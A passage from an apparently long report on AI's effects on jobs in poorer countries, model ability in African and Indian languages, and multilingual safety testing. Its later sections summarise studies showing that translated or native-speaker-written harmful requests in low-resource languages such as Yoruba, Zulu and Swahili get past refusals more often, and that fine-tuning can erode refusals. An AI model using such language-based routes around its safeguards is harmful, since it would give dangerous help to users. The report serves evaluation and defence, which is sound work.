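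Call centres are a larger test because they employ far more people than most online marketplaces and their work is highly exposed to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, forecast that customer support would be "totally gone", as Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) repeats a projection that the Philippine outsourcing industry will lose almost 90% of its workforce to AI.

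The Philippine outsourcing industry has grown so far. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan reports that it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Contact centres and business process firms added roughly 60,000 workers that year to reach 1.68 million. These figures come from the industry association, which has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the cut looks partly like a correction of an overambitious plan. Reaching the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025.

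Worldwide call centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters with no such fall. The decline began in high-income countries, so both sets of figures can be right if some of the remaining work moved to places like the Philippines. In May 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) still reported rapid growth in call centre jobs overseas.

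Revelio Labs also compared call centre employment in middle-income countries with other office and administrative work in the same countries. The two moved together before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards call centre employment stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. This comparison is more useful because it removes the effect of a general boom or recession, although it can't separate AI from other changes specific to call centres. For example, American politicians are considering restrictions on offshore call centres, and clients may delay expansion before any law passes.

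Individual workers can also lose out even when the total number of jobs grows. In the middle-income countries studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who leave and take another job move into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The evidence for programmers in India is weaker. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) examined hiring by 4,509 firms with staff there as AI coding assistants spread. The paper measures effects from the time of a contract review. Four quarters after that review, technical hiring in India was lower by 0.060 log points, or about 6%, with a standard error of 0.189. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. The study therefore detected no effect, but it could easily have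 missed a large one.

### Exposure to adoption in other countries

Country-level indices have no term for who buys the work, and the correction for internet access doesn't add one. For an outsourced job, what matters more is whether the client has adopted AI. A simple extension would be:

work within reach of AI in use = *x* × [(1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *g*]

Here *x* is the occupation's exposure score and *f* is the share of its work done for foreign clients. *h* is the share of local clients and employers that have adopted suitable AI, and *g* is the same share for foreign ones.

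Suppose two clerks in the same poor country both score 0.7 on a standard exposure index, and that 5% of local employers and 40% of foreign clients have adopted AI. The first clerk works only for local businesses, so her result is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The second does 90% of her work for foreign clients, so hers is 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.26. The second clerk's work is about seven times as exposed to AI already in use, but the index gives both clerks the same score. The formula doesn't predict job losses, because clients who save money with AI may buy more services.

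This omission matters most for a few middle-income countries that export services. According to Betai and Chen, India has about 36% of the global market for outsourced IT and business services, with more than 4 million workers, and the industry accounts for 7% to 11% of Philippine national income. The World Bank reports that generative AI is reshaping jobs in South Asia, especially in globally connected firms. Few clerks in Mali work for foreign clients, so slow local adoption probably protects them better than it protects call centre staff in Manila.

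### What would count as a failed forecast

Predictions built on exposure scores can be proved wrong only if they specify when and where something should happen. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* gives no date for the 90% projection for Philippine outsourcing, so growth in 2025 counts against a rapid collapse but can't refute the projection. The prediction by Gmyrek and colleagues that disruption will reach poor countries before productivity gains do also needs a date.

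A fair test of whether the ranking predicts AI use would compare people in the same country who have similar schooling and internet access. If connected market traders in Burkina Faso used AI as much as connected clerks did, the ranking would have failed there, even if both groups used it far less than Americans.

The ILO–NASK gradients imply that workers in automation-prone occupations should lose ground to those in jobs that AI mostly helps. Most of the evidence that this has begun comes from the United States or from online marketplaces. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 21% fall in freelance postings for writing, coding and similar tasks relative to manual-intensive ones. They also cite a fall of about 13% in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed peers. The prediction would fail in a poorer country if employers or clients adopted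 AI widely and the two groups' hours and pay still moved together for several years. A lack of job losses before wide adoption does not test the prediction.

*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 90% of surveyed firms in rich countries said AI had not changed their employment over the past three years. Finding no effect on employment in Kenya would therefore not by itself show that a forecast built on rich economies doesn't hold there.

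Headcounts do not show when informal workers move to worse-paid work. To track this, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly about their hours, earnings and customers, and ask whether the businesses they sell to have started using AI.

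## Tests of AI ability in other languages

An AI tool may work less well for a clerk who types in Hausa or Bengali than for one who types in English. Neither exposure scores nor usage records account for such differences.

### Less text, more tokens

Models have little text to learn from in low-resource languages, and the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page notes that the shortage mainly affects languages spoken in poorer countries. Some abilities carry over between languages, so a model that can add in English can usually add in Hausa once it understands the question. Local facts carry over less well. If few people have written about how a Nigerian state registers land, a model can't learn it from text about American land law.

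The price of a model's reply also depends on the language. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge for each one. Common English words tend to be single tokens, while words in languages with less training text tend to break into several. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's token list, English text has 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64 (1.35 times as many as English), Yoruba 2.26 (1.85 times) and Amharic 8.97 (7.36 times).

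Somide treats these ratios as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. But they compare words, and languages differ in how many words a sentence needs:

tokens per sentence = tokens per word × words per sentence

Suppose a ten-word English sentence takes eleven words in Hausa and seven in Amharic, which often attaches prepositions and pronouns to other words. The sentence would then have 12.2 tokens in English, 18.0 in Hausa and 62.8 in Amharic. Hausa would cost about 1.5 times as much as English, slightly more than Somide's ratio for Hausa, and Amharic about 5.1 times as much, well below Somide's ratio for Amharic. Differences in word count also affect Somide's estimate that a customer service assistant handling a million queries a month would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic.

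Developers can reduce the penalty by including more tokens for neglected scripts in a model's token list. With the token list of Gemma 4, an open Google model, the Amharic ratio falls from 7.36 to 2.47. The choice of alphabet can matter as much as the language. Bambara in Latin letters needs about twice as many tokens per word as English, but text in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and related languages, needs nearly nine times as many.

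### Three ways to build a test

Many tests in other languages begin as English ones. The items below are invented, with the Hausa questions described in English.

| Method | Example item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | "How much change does Mary get from $10?" becomes a Hausa question in which "change" means "alteration" | The model can lose marks for the translator's mistake |
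| Translation checked by people | "How many justices sit on the US Supreme Court?" in correct Hausa | It tests knowledge of America |
| Questions written locally | "Who grants a statutory right of occupancy over urban land in Nigeria?" (the state governor) | A wrong answer may reflect poor Hausa or poor knowledge of Nigerian law |

Translation errors usually lower a score, because even a fluent speaker couldn't answer a garbled question. They can also raise it when a machine translator leaves technical terms in English or keeps English word order, because this makes the question easier for a model trained mostly on English than one a Hausa speaker would naturally write. If the English original is online, the model may also have been trained on the answer.

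American content can also distort a score in either direction. Models are trained on plenty of text about the US Supreme Court, so a test full of questions about it probably overstates how well they would answer questions about Nigerian courts. But where customs differ, such as in when a bill counts as overdue, a model can lose marks for an answer that is sensible locally.

Locally written questions avoid both problems, but they make comparison harder. A score of 50% on Nigerian land law in Hausa might mean that the questions are difficult in any language. To find out, researchers need to ask the model the same questions in English.

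### Strong in Swahili, weak in Wolof

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers several models' results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. Translation into African languages was especially hard, because a model must write the language as well as understand it. On sorting texts by topic, however, Gemini 2.0 did about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. This task is fairly easy, because a few familiar words can reveal that a text is about sport.

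Averages across African languages hide very large differences. Somide compared token costs with published scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 15 languages. The tests are human translations of English ones and cover general knowledge, inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and school mathematics.

| Language | Tokens per word relative to English | General knowledge | Inference | Mathematics |
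|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 76.8% | 71.5% | 74.8% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 67.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 61.6% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 56.8% | 71.8% | 49.2% |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 60.8% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 34.8% | 52.7% | 23.6% |

The number of tokens a language needs for the same text was almost uncorrelated with accuracy across the 15 languages (0.04). Swahili and Wolof need nearly the same number, but GPT-4o averaged 74% in Swahili and 37% in Wolof. Somide plausibly attributes this difference to the amount of training text, which the study did not measure.

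GPT-4o's inference score for Lingala looks suspicious. It got 32.7%, and guessing would give about 33% because each question has three possible answers. Yet it answered 60.8% of the general knowledge questions in Lingala correctly. A fault in the translation or the prompt may explain the low inference score better than poor knowledge of Lingala.

Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and most are not in any of these tests. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) report in *Sunflower* that leading models are strong in a few common languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, but patchy in others. The team, at Sunbird AI in Uganda, built two models on Qwen 3, an open Chinese model. These had the best comprehension of any model in most Ugandan languages, which suggests that a regional group can fill some of the gaps without training a model from scratch.

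### Indian questions, in English and in Indian languages

India has some of the most useful tests because several use Indian material and allow a comparison with English. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 29 models on Indian agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. Models did better in English than in Hindi in all four fields. A translated American test would have missed much of this material, and a Hindi-only test would not have shown how much of the difficulty came from the language.

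*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further, with 3,471 questions and answers drawn from Indian school curricula, examination materials and reference books. The questions are in English, with translations into 19 Indian languages. If a model gets a fact wrong in both English and Bengali, it probably lacks the knowledge, but if it gets the fact wrong only in Bengali, the problem is probably the language or the translation.

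A leading commercial model did much better than the rest. Among models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam 30B, which specialises in Indian languages, in every Indian language tested. But in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an Indian government test suite, the local model Sarvam-M beat larger models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) on a test of Indian cultural knowledge. The two tests used different models and questions, so both results can be right. A buyer who saw only one result could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether to choose a local model.

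Developers make such comparisons harder by choosing different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no test of Indian languages has become standard. For example, it lists only a test of which answers people prefer for Sarvam-105B, but also lists a test of language understanding for the smaller Sarvam-30B.

The lowest scores come from questions in less well-supported languages. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 13,000 human-compiled multiple-choice questions in 11 languages. The study classes four of these, including Gujarati and Marathi, as low-resource and the other seven, including Bodo, Santali and Maithili, as extremely low-resource. Gemini 2.5 averaged 58%, GPT-5 45% and DeepSeek 3.2 43.1%. Some questions test grammar and others test facts. The averages do not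 measure a gap with English, because a hard question about Sanskrit grammar would be hard in any language.

Models can also understand a request and still fail to carry it out. *IndicIFEval* (2026) has about 800 examples in each of 14 Indian languages, some adapted from English prompts and others generated from native Indian content. A computer can check each reply against a rule. Models mostly followed formatting instructions, such as "answer in three bullet points". They did much worse with rules about vocabulary, such as using a particular Bengali word twice, and with tasks that involved more than one language. Models have become better at following instructions in high-resource languages, but across the wider group of languages they still do much worse than in English.

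### Whether the gap has narrowed

In 2024, OpenAI compared several models on school science questions in English and African languages and published the results in a system card, a developer's document about a model's abilities and risks. GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the company's cheap general-purpose model, so their scores show how performance changed for people using basic services.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Gap with English, in percentage points |
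|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3% | 93.9% | – |
| Hausa | 26.1% | 58.5% | 54.2 to 35.4 |
| Amharic | 6.1% | 42.7% | 74.2 to 51.2 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9% | 37.4% | 53.4 to 56.5 |

The gap shrank considerably in Hausa and Amharic but grew slightly in Northern Sotho, a South African language. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Amharic score is far below chance for four-option multiple-choice questions. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, so some of the later gain may have come from following the answer format more often.

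Whether the Hausa gap narrowed also depends on the measure. Wrong answers fell from 19.7% to 6.1% in English and from 73.9% to 41.5% in Hausa. The gap shrank in percentage points, but the Hausa error rate went from nearly four times the English rate to nearly seven times. The ratio may matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a reply.

OpenAI reported that the full GPT-4o also narrowed the gap on a sample of underrepresented languages. But *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) still described a large gap in ability and safety between a small group of dominant languages and the rest. *IndicIFEval*, from early 2026, also suggests a gap for Indian languages.

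The results suggest that the gap with English is narrower in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and the larger Indian languages, at least on some tasks, but there is little sign of this in languages such as Northern Sotho or Wolof. Most of these tests predate the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is from July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is from September, nine months after *IndicParam* reported results for GPT-5. Newer models probably score higher in many of these languages, but they also score higher in English, so the gap could have narrowed or widened.

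### Public service questions in 166 countries

Some of the apparent language gap may be a lack of information about a country. *RADAR*, a study for the World Bank (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), tested GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 public services in 166 countries. It told each model where the user lived, made a simple request such as "How do I renew my ID?", then asked about websites and details such as waiting times. Language models marked the replies out of 10.

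Countries whose government websites are in English scored 0.34 points higher, after adjustment for income, internet use, population and how well the government functions. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full volume of that year's *World Development Report*, reports an advantage of 0.2 to 0.4 points for countries where English is the main official language. The effect is modest compared with the standard deviation of scores between countries, which is 0.79. Rwanda, Uganda, Kenya and India did especially well for their income, but so did Ecuador and Uzbekistan, where few people use English.

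The researchers held every conversation in English, so the lower scores for French- or Portuguese-speaking countries reflect the information the models had or could find about those countries, not difficulty with questions in another language. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency for English questions to favour English documents may also have contributed.

An invented example separates the two gaps, using the share of correct answers.

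| Subject of the questions | Asked in English | Asked in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| British public services | 90% | 75% |
| Nigerian public services | 70% | 50% |

For questions about Nigerian services, the score falls 20 points when the language changes from English to Hausa (the language gap). In English, it also falls 20 points when the country changes from Britain to Nigeria (the local knowledge gap). A Hausa speaker asking about Nigeria faces both gaps, and gets 50% where an English speaker asking about Britain gets 90%. *RADAR* covers many countries, but only in English. A translated American test roughly covers questions about a rich country in different languages, while *BhashaBench V1* and *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* cover questions about India in English and Indian languages. A test covering both countries in both languages would show a government whether it most needs better language data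 or better information about its services.

The *RADAR* markers looked for specific, detailed answers with working links to official sources, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The study lacked the means to do that for 20 services in 166 countries. The part of the score for official sources, worth up to 3 points, averaged 2.04 in high-income countries and 1.04 in low-income ones. No other part differed by more than 0.40 between the two groups. A correct answer without a link would lose marks, even if the relevant office had no web page. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) tests factual accuracy, but only for services in the United Kingdom.

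The list of services also suits rich countries better. It includes tracking a tax refund and claiming unemployment benefits, which few informal workers in a country like Mali would do. The gap between high- and low-income countries was 2.90 points for booking an appointment with a family doctor and 1.18 for filing income taxes. In many poor countries, the useful answer to the question about booking a doctor is to go to the nearest clinic early and wait. A model could give that advice and score badly because no official page includes it.

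Jordan and colleagues also found that scores were higher for countries whose main administrative language is common on the web, while the amount of text in indigenous languages made no difference. They conclude that publishing in Hausa or Quechua does not benefit a government through what models learn in training. But their test included no questions in those languages, so it could not have detected a benefit to people who ask in them. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the World Bank's advice that governments make more local-language text available.

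### Spoken questions

The ability scores above come from tests that use written text, but many potential users cannot read, or cannot read the language they speak at home. The World Bank suggests governments consider voice tools that also work offline to reach rural and underserved people, although these may cost more to adapt at first.

A voice tool can fail where a text tool would not. Many systems first turn speech into text, then pass the text to a language model. If the system transcribes 80% of questions well enough to answer and the model gets 70% of those right, the caller receives a correct answer to 56% of questions (0.8 × 0.7), although the model would score 70% on a written test. Some newer models process sound directly, but they must still be trained on recordings of the language.

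Tone adds to the difficulty in languages such as Yoruba, where *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ́* a hoe and *ọkọ̀* a vehicle. A system that misses the tone has to guess the word from context. Callers also have regional accents, mix languages within a sentence and ring from noisy markets, and tests on professionally translated text cover none of these problems. A useful test would use questions that the intended users record on their own phones, and have local speakers judge the spoken replies, though only a trial could show whether those replies improve anyone's care or income.

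## Tests of AI safety in other languages

A model that answers a trader's questions well in Hausa may also help with a fraud in Hausa that it would refuse in English. Researchers usually test for this by translating harmful requests. Most of the studies below report a failure rate, the share of requests that get past the model's safeguards. The studies don't all count failures the same way, and in some languages the counting rule changes the result greatly.

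### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train the model to predict text from a huge collection in many languages, which is how it learns languages such as Swahili and Bengali. They then train it on examples of good and bad replies, including refusals. Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that most of the data for this second stage is in English. A model can therefore respond in Swahili without having been trained on any Swahili refusals, and its safety in Swahili then depends on whether its safety training in English carries over.

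To study this, researchers look at the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. Each request produces a long list of numbers, a vector, and similar requests tend to produce similar vectors. Subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives what researchers call the refusal direction:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In a simplified account, the model refuses a request with vector *h* if it lies far enough along this direction, past a threshold *τ*:

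*r* · *h* > *τ*

The invented scores below, with a threshold of 5, show two ways in which this can go wrong.

| Language | Score of a harmful request | Score of a harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 1 | The model refuses the harmful request |
| Language A | 4 | 1 | The model separates the two but answers both |
| Language B | 1.3 | 1.2 | The model barely separates the two and answers both |

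Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) argue that most failures look like language A. For *Minionese*, a benchmark presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the model's internal vectors. In 13 better-resourced languages, the classifiers generally scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even though the models often answered harmful requests in some of those languages. In those cases, the vectors contained the information that a request was harmful, but it did not trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than guessing when they used vectors from the later stages of the model's calculation, which is more like language B.

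This is good evidence that the models distinguish between the two kinds of request, but weaker evidence that they understand the harm. The team made each harmless request by replacing the harmful phrases in a harmful one, so a classifier could do well just by recognising certain words.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 14 languages, puts more weight on poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. It found that the two often lie too close together in a model's internal representations outside English, although the refusal direction is roughly the same in every language where the model refuses reliably.

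Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When Ivanova strengthened the English refusal signal inside the model, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Strengthening the English signal therefore helps much less in languages the model knows poorly.

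### Hausa, Twi, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in four African languages. They calculated a harmful-minus-harmless vector for each language and projected it onto the English one:

share retained = (*r*(English) · *r*(language)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

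Suppose the English vector is (10, 0) and the Hausa vector is (0.5, 7). The share retained is 5 / 100, or 5%. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests in Hausa, but in a direction almost unrelated to refusal.

The share retained was below 10% in 11 of the 12 language and model combinations that the paper tabulates, and in six of those 11 it was negative for directly translated requests. The exception was Swahili in Meta's Llama, at 27%. Having native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local speech and circumstances made no consistent difference.

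These percentages describe a model's internal state and are not refusal rates. Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that the models would produce a standard refusal phrase, which averaged about 1%. That estimate misses refusals that use unexpected words or the wrong language, and the models often switched languages.

The study is less clear on whether the models understood the requests. Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which fits the account of a model that understands a request but fails to refuse it. But the native speakers who read the outputs judged Mistral's understanding weak in all four languages, and Qwen2.5 produced badly corrupted Amharic. The paper also suggests that the models encode the concepts, because direct and localised versions of a request produce nearly identical vectors. However, two versions of a sentence in the same language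 share many words, so their vectors could be similar even if the model understood neither.

All the models in the study have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers did not specifically train them to refuse in African languages. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

### Failure rates in 18 languages and in ten

Ifebi and colleagues took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English test, and had Google Translate put them into the other languages. They sorted their 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available:

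- **Tier 1:** English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- **Tier 2:** Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- **Tier 3:** Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- **Tier 4:** Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed on about 8% of requests in tier 1 and nearly 80% in tier 4. It failed on every request in Yoruba and on 97% in Zulu. In tier 4, Qwen2.5-7B failed on an average of about 55% of requests, and Aya Expanse 8B, which its developer designed for multilingual use, on about 35%. Failure rates also varied widely within tiers. Hindi and Swahili are both in tier 3, but Llama failed on only 15% of the Hindi requests, while Qwen and Aya failed on more than 90% of the Swahili ones.

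The paper also describes a sharp change between tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of cases in tier 2 and 31% in tier 3. A case appears to be one language combined with one way of writing the request. The drop supports the idea of a threshold, but each tier has only four languages, so it could reflect the choice of languages.

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models, two of them large commercial models, in ten languages. The table gives, for five of the languages, the share of unsafe replies to 200 plain requests from HarmBench, another standard test.

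| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 15.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |

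The gaps are large in the four open models and small in the two commercial ones. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 70B did worse than Llama 8B in English and nearly as badly in Telugu. All six models are old by late-2026 standards. The Llama and Qwen models and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Sonnet 4 from 2025.

*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, proposes a simple way to compare such results. It defines the share of English refusals lost in a language as

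loss = 1 − *R*(language) / *R*(English)

where *R* is the refusal rate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 98.1% of harmful requests in English and 17.1% in Yoruba, a loss of 83%. Google's Gemma 2 9B refused 99.6% and 43.4%, a loss of 56%.

### The same model, 36% or 96%

Ifebi and colleagues sent Qwen2.5-7B requests from AdvBench in Swahili and found a failure rate of 96%. Atil and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model and found a rate of 36%. The two studies used overlapping sets of requests and may have translated them differently, but the difference in scoring rules probably explains more of the gap.

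Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply other than a refusal as a failure. They filtered out incoherent replies by checking only language, characters and length, so a fluent reply that did not address the prompt would still count. Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe replies as failures and kept invalid ones in a separate category.

Let *u* be the share of requests that a model understands, and *f* its failure rate on those. If it gives an irrelevant answer whenever it misunderstands, the two rules give:

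unsafe replies only: *u* × *f*

any reply that is not a refusal: *u* × *f* + (1 − *u*)

If a model understands half the requests and gives harmful help on 30% of those, its measured failure rate is 15% when only harmful help counts as a failure and 65% when any reply other than a refusal does. A model with a poor grasp of Swahili will therefore look safer than it is under the first rule and more dangerous under the second. A Kenyan regulator can't tell from either rate how often the model fails on requests it understands, which is 30% here. The very high rates in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik all come from studies that used the second rule, so they probably include many confused replies as well as harmful help.

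### What native speakers changed

Poor translation, like poor understanding, can make a model look safer than it is. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested commercial models in English and four languages spoken in southern and eastern Africa. They first ran machine-translated conversations automatically, then had native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation. The average failure rate rose from 59.8% in the automated conversations to 75.8% with native speakers.

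| Language | Automated | With native speakers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

In the automated results alone, the models appeared much safer in isiXhosa than in English. Some of this apparent safety was a failure to communicate, since the automated conversations in isiXhosa and isiZulu also produced more unrelated and nonsensical replies.

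The 16-point rise is not a clean measure of translation quality, however, because English rose by 15 points without being translated. The human testers could also adapt to the model's replies, and their skill varied widely, with rates from 29% to 79% among those working in isiZulu. Swahili had only one tester. The automated rates also appear to average seven models, while people tested three. A simple average of the five human rates is 72%, so the published 75.8% presumably gives more weight to languages with more conversations. Marx and Dunaiski have shown that automated testing can understate failure, but not how much of the difference came from bad translation.

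### Automated markers and human ones

Most studies use another language model to mark the replies, because having people read thousands of them in ten languages is slow and expensive. These markers can perform very badly in some languages. Mustafa and Wu cite results in which one marker, WildGuard, scored 78.9% at detecting harmful content in Singlish, Singapore's everyday mixture of English with other languages, and 2.3% in Tamil. Ifebi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used WildGuard, but they translated the replies into English first. This avoids the problem but can add translation errors.

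Government AI safety institutes tested AI safety in different languages in a joint exercise led by Singapore, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and used them to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The main purpose was to develop a common method, so the participants treated the models' scores as secondary.

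The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, summarises the results. Automated marking differed materially from human experts' judgements in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of training text and Japan is rich, so the amount of data in a language is not a reliable guide to whether automated marking will work in it, and each language needs its own check. Across the five types of harm tested, the models were weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to get round their safeguards, especially outside English.

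A marker can also agree well with people on average and still be too imprecise to compare languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to mark replies as safe or unsafe. Two of the researchers checked 300 replies and agreed with its verdicts in 93% and 97% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Bengali, though with only 30 replies per language. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet marked the replies instead, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, a bigger difference than many of the gaps between languages in large models.

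### Small gaps in some large models

The study by Zhang and colleagues is also the best evidence that the language gap has become small, at least in commercial models. It covers 16 models from five developers in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Most models ran at four settings that control how varied their replies are, giving 61 configurations, each of which answered every request ten times. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. English had the highest failure rate of any language in 22 of the 61 configurations.

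Grok accounts for 16 of those 22 configurations. Its models failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A separate check found that Grok had misunderstood only about 2% of requests, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek accounts for four more, but its overall failure rate was only about 3%, so any gap between languages would be small. GPT models often followed the more familiar pattern, failing most often in Swahili or Javanese. The language gap therefore seems to depend on the developer's choices as well as on the amount of text in a language.

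Some of the requests were faulty. Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems or worse in 11%. One translation had turned a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up. An automated check also rated 14% of the original requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about protecting a credit card from criminals, which a model can usefully answer. Errors like these can hide a real gap between languages or create a false one. But Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder individual requests were in other languages.

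Other studies found similar results for single, direct requests. Marx and Dunaiski found that only DeepSeek had a failure rate above 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. By contrast, researchers in 2023 measured a rate of 83% for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. But English still had the lowest rate in every model Marx and Dunaiski tested. Each of their rates comes from only 47 requests. Atil and colleagues' comparison of Sonnet 4 in English and Bengali is also based on small counts, 12 unsafe replies against three.

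There is little evidence on the strongest models of 2026. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Arabic and French are used in many poor countries, but the result doesn't cover Swahili, Hausa or Bengali. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested were small and cheap, and the newest came out in late 2025.

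A small gap between languages on direct requests can widen when someone deliberately tries to defeat the safeguards. In one such test by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o failed on 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali, while Sonnet 4 failed on none in English and nearly half in Swahili. The size of the gap depends on the test, however. In a different one, GPT-4o failed on about 60% of requests in both English and Bengali.

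The evidence that safety gaps between languages are small is strongest for large commercial models, direct requests and languages with at least a moderate amount of text. We can infer little from it about open models like those that PROMPTS in Kenya and Sunbird AI in Uganda adapted, and the tests above don't show how safe either service is. Ifebi and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless text in a low-resource language was enough to undermine a model's refusals. A local team that improves a model's Luganda should therefore retest its refusals afterwards, in both Luganda and English.

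### Harms missing from the English list

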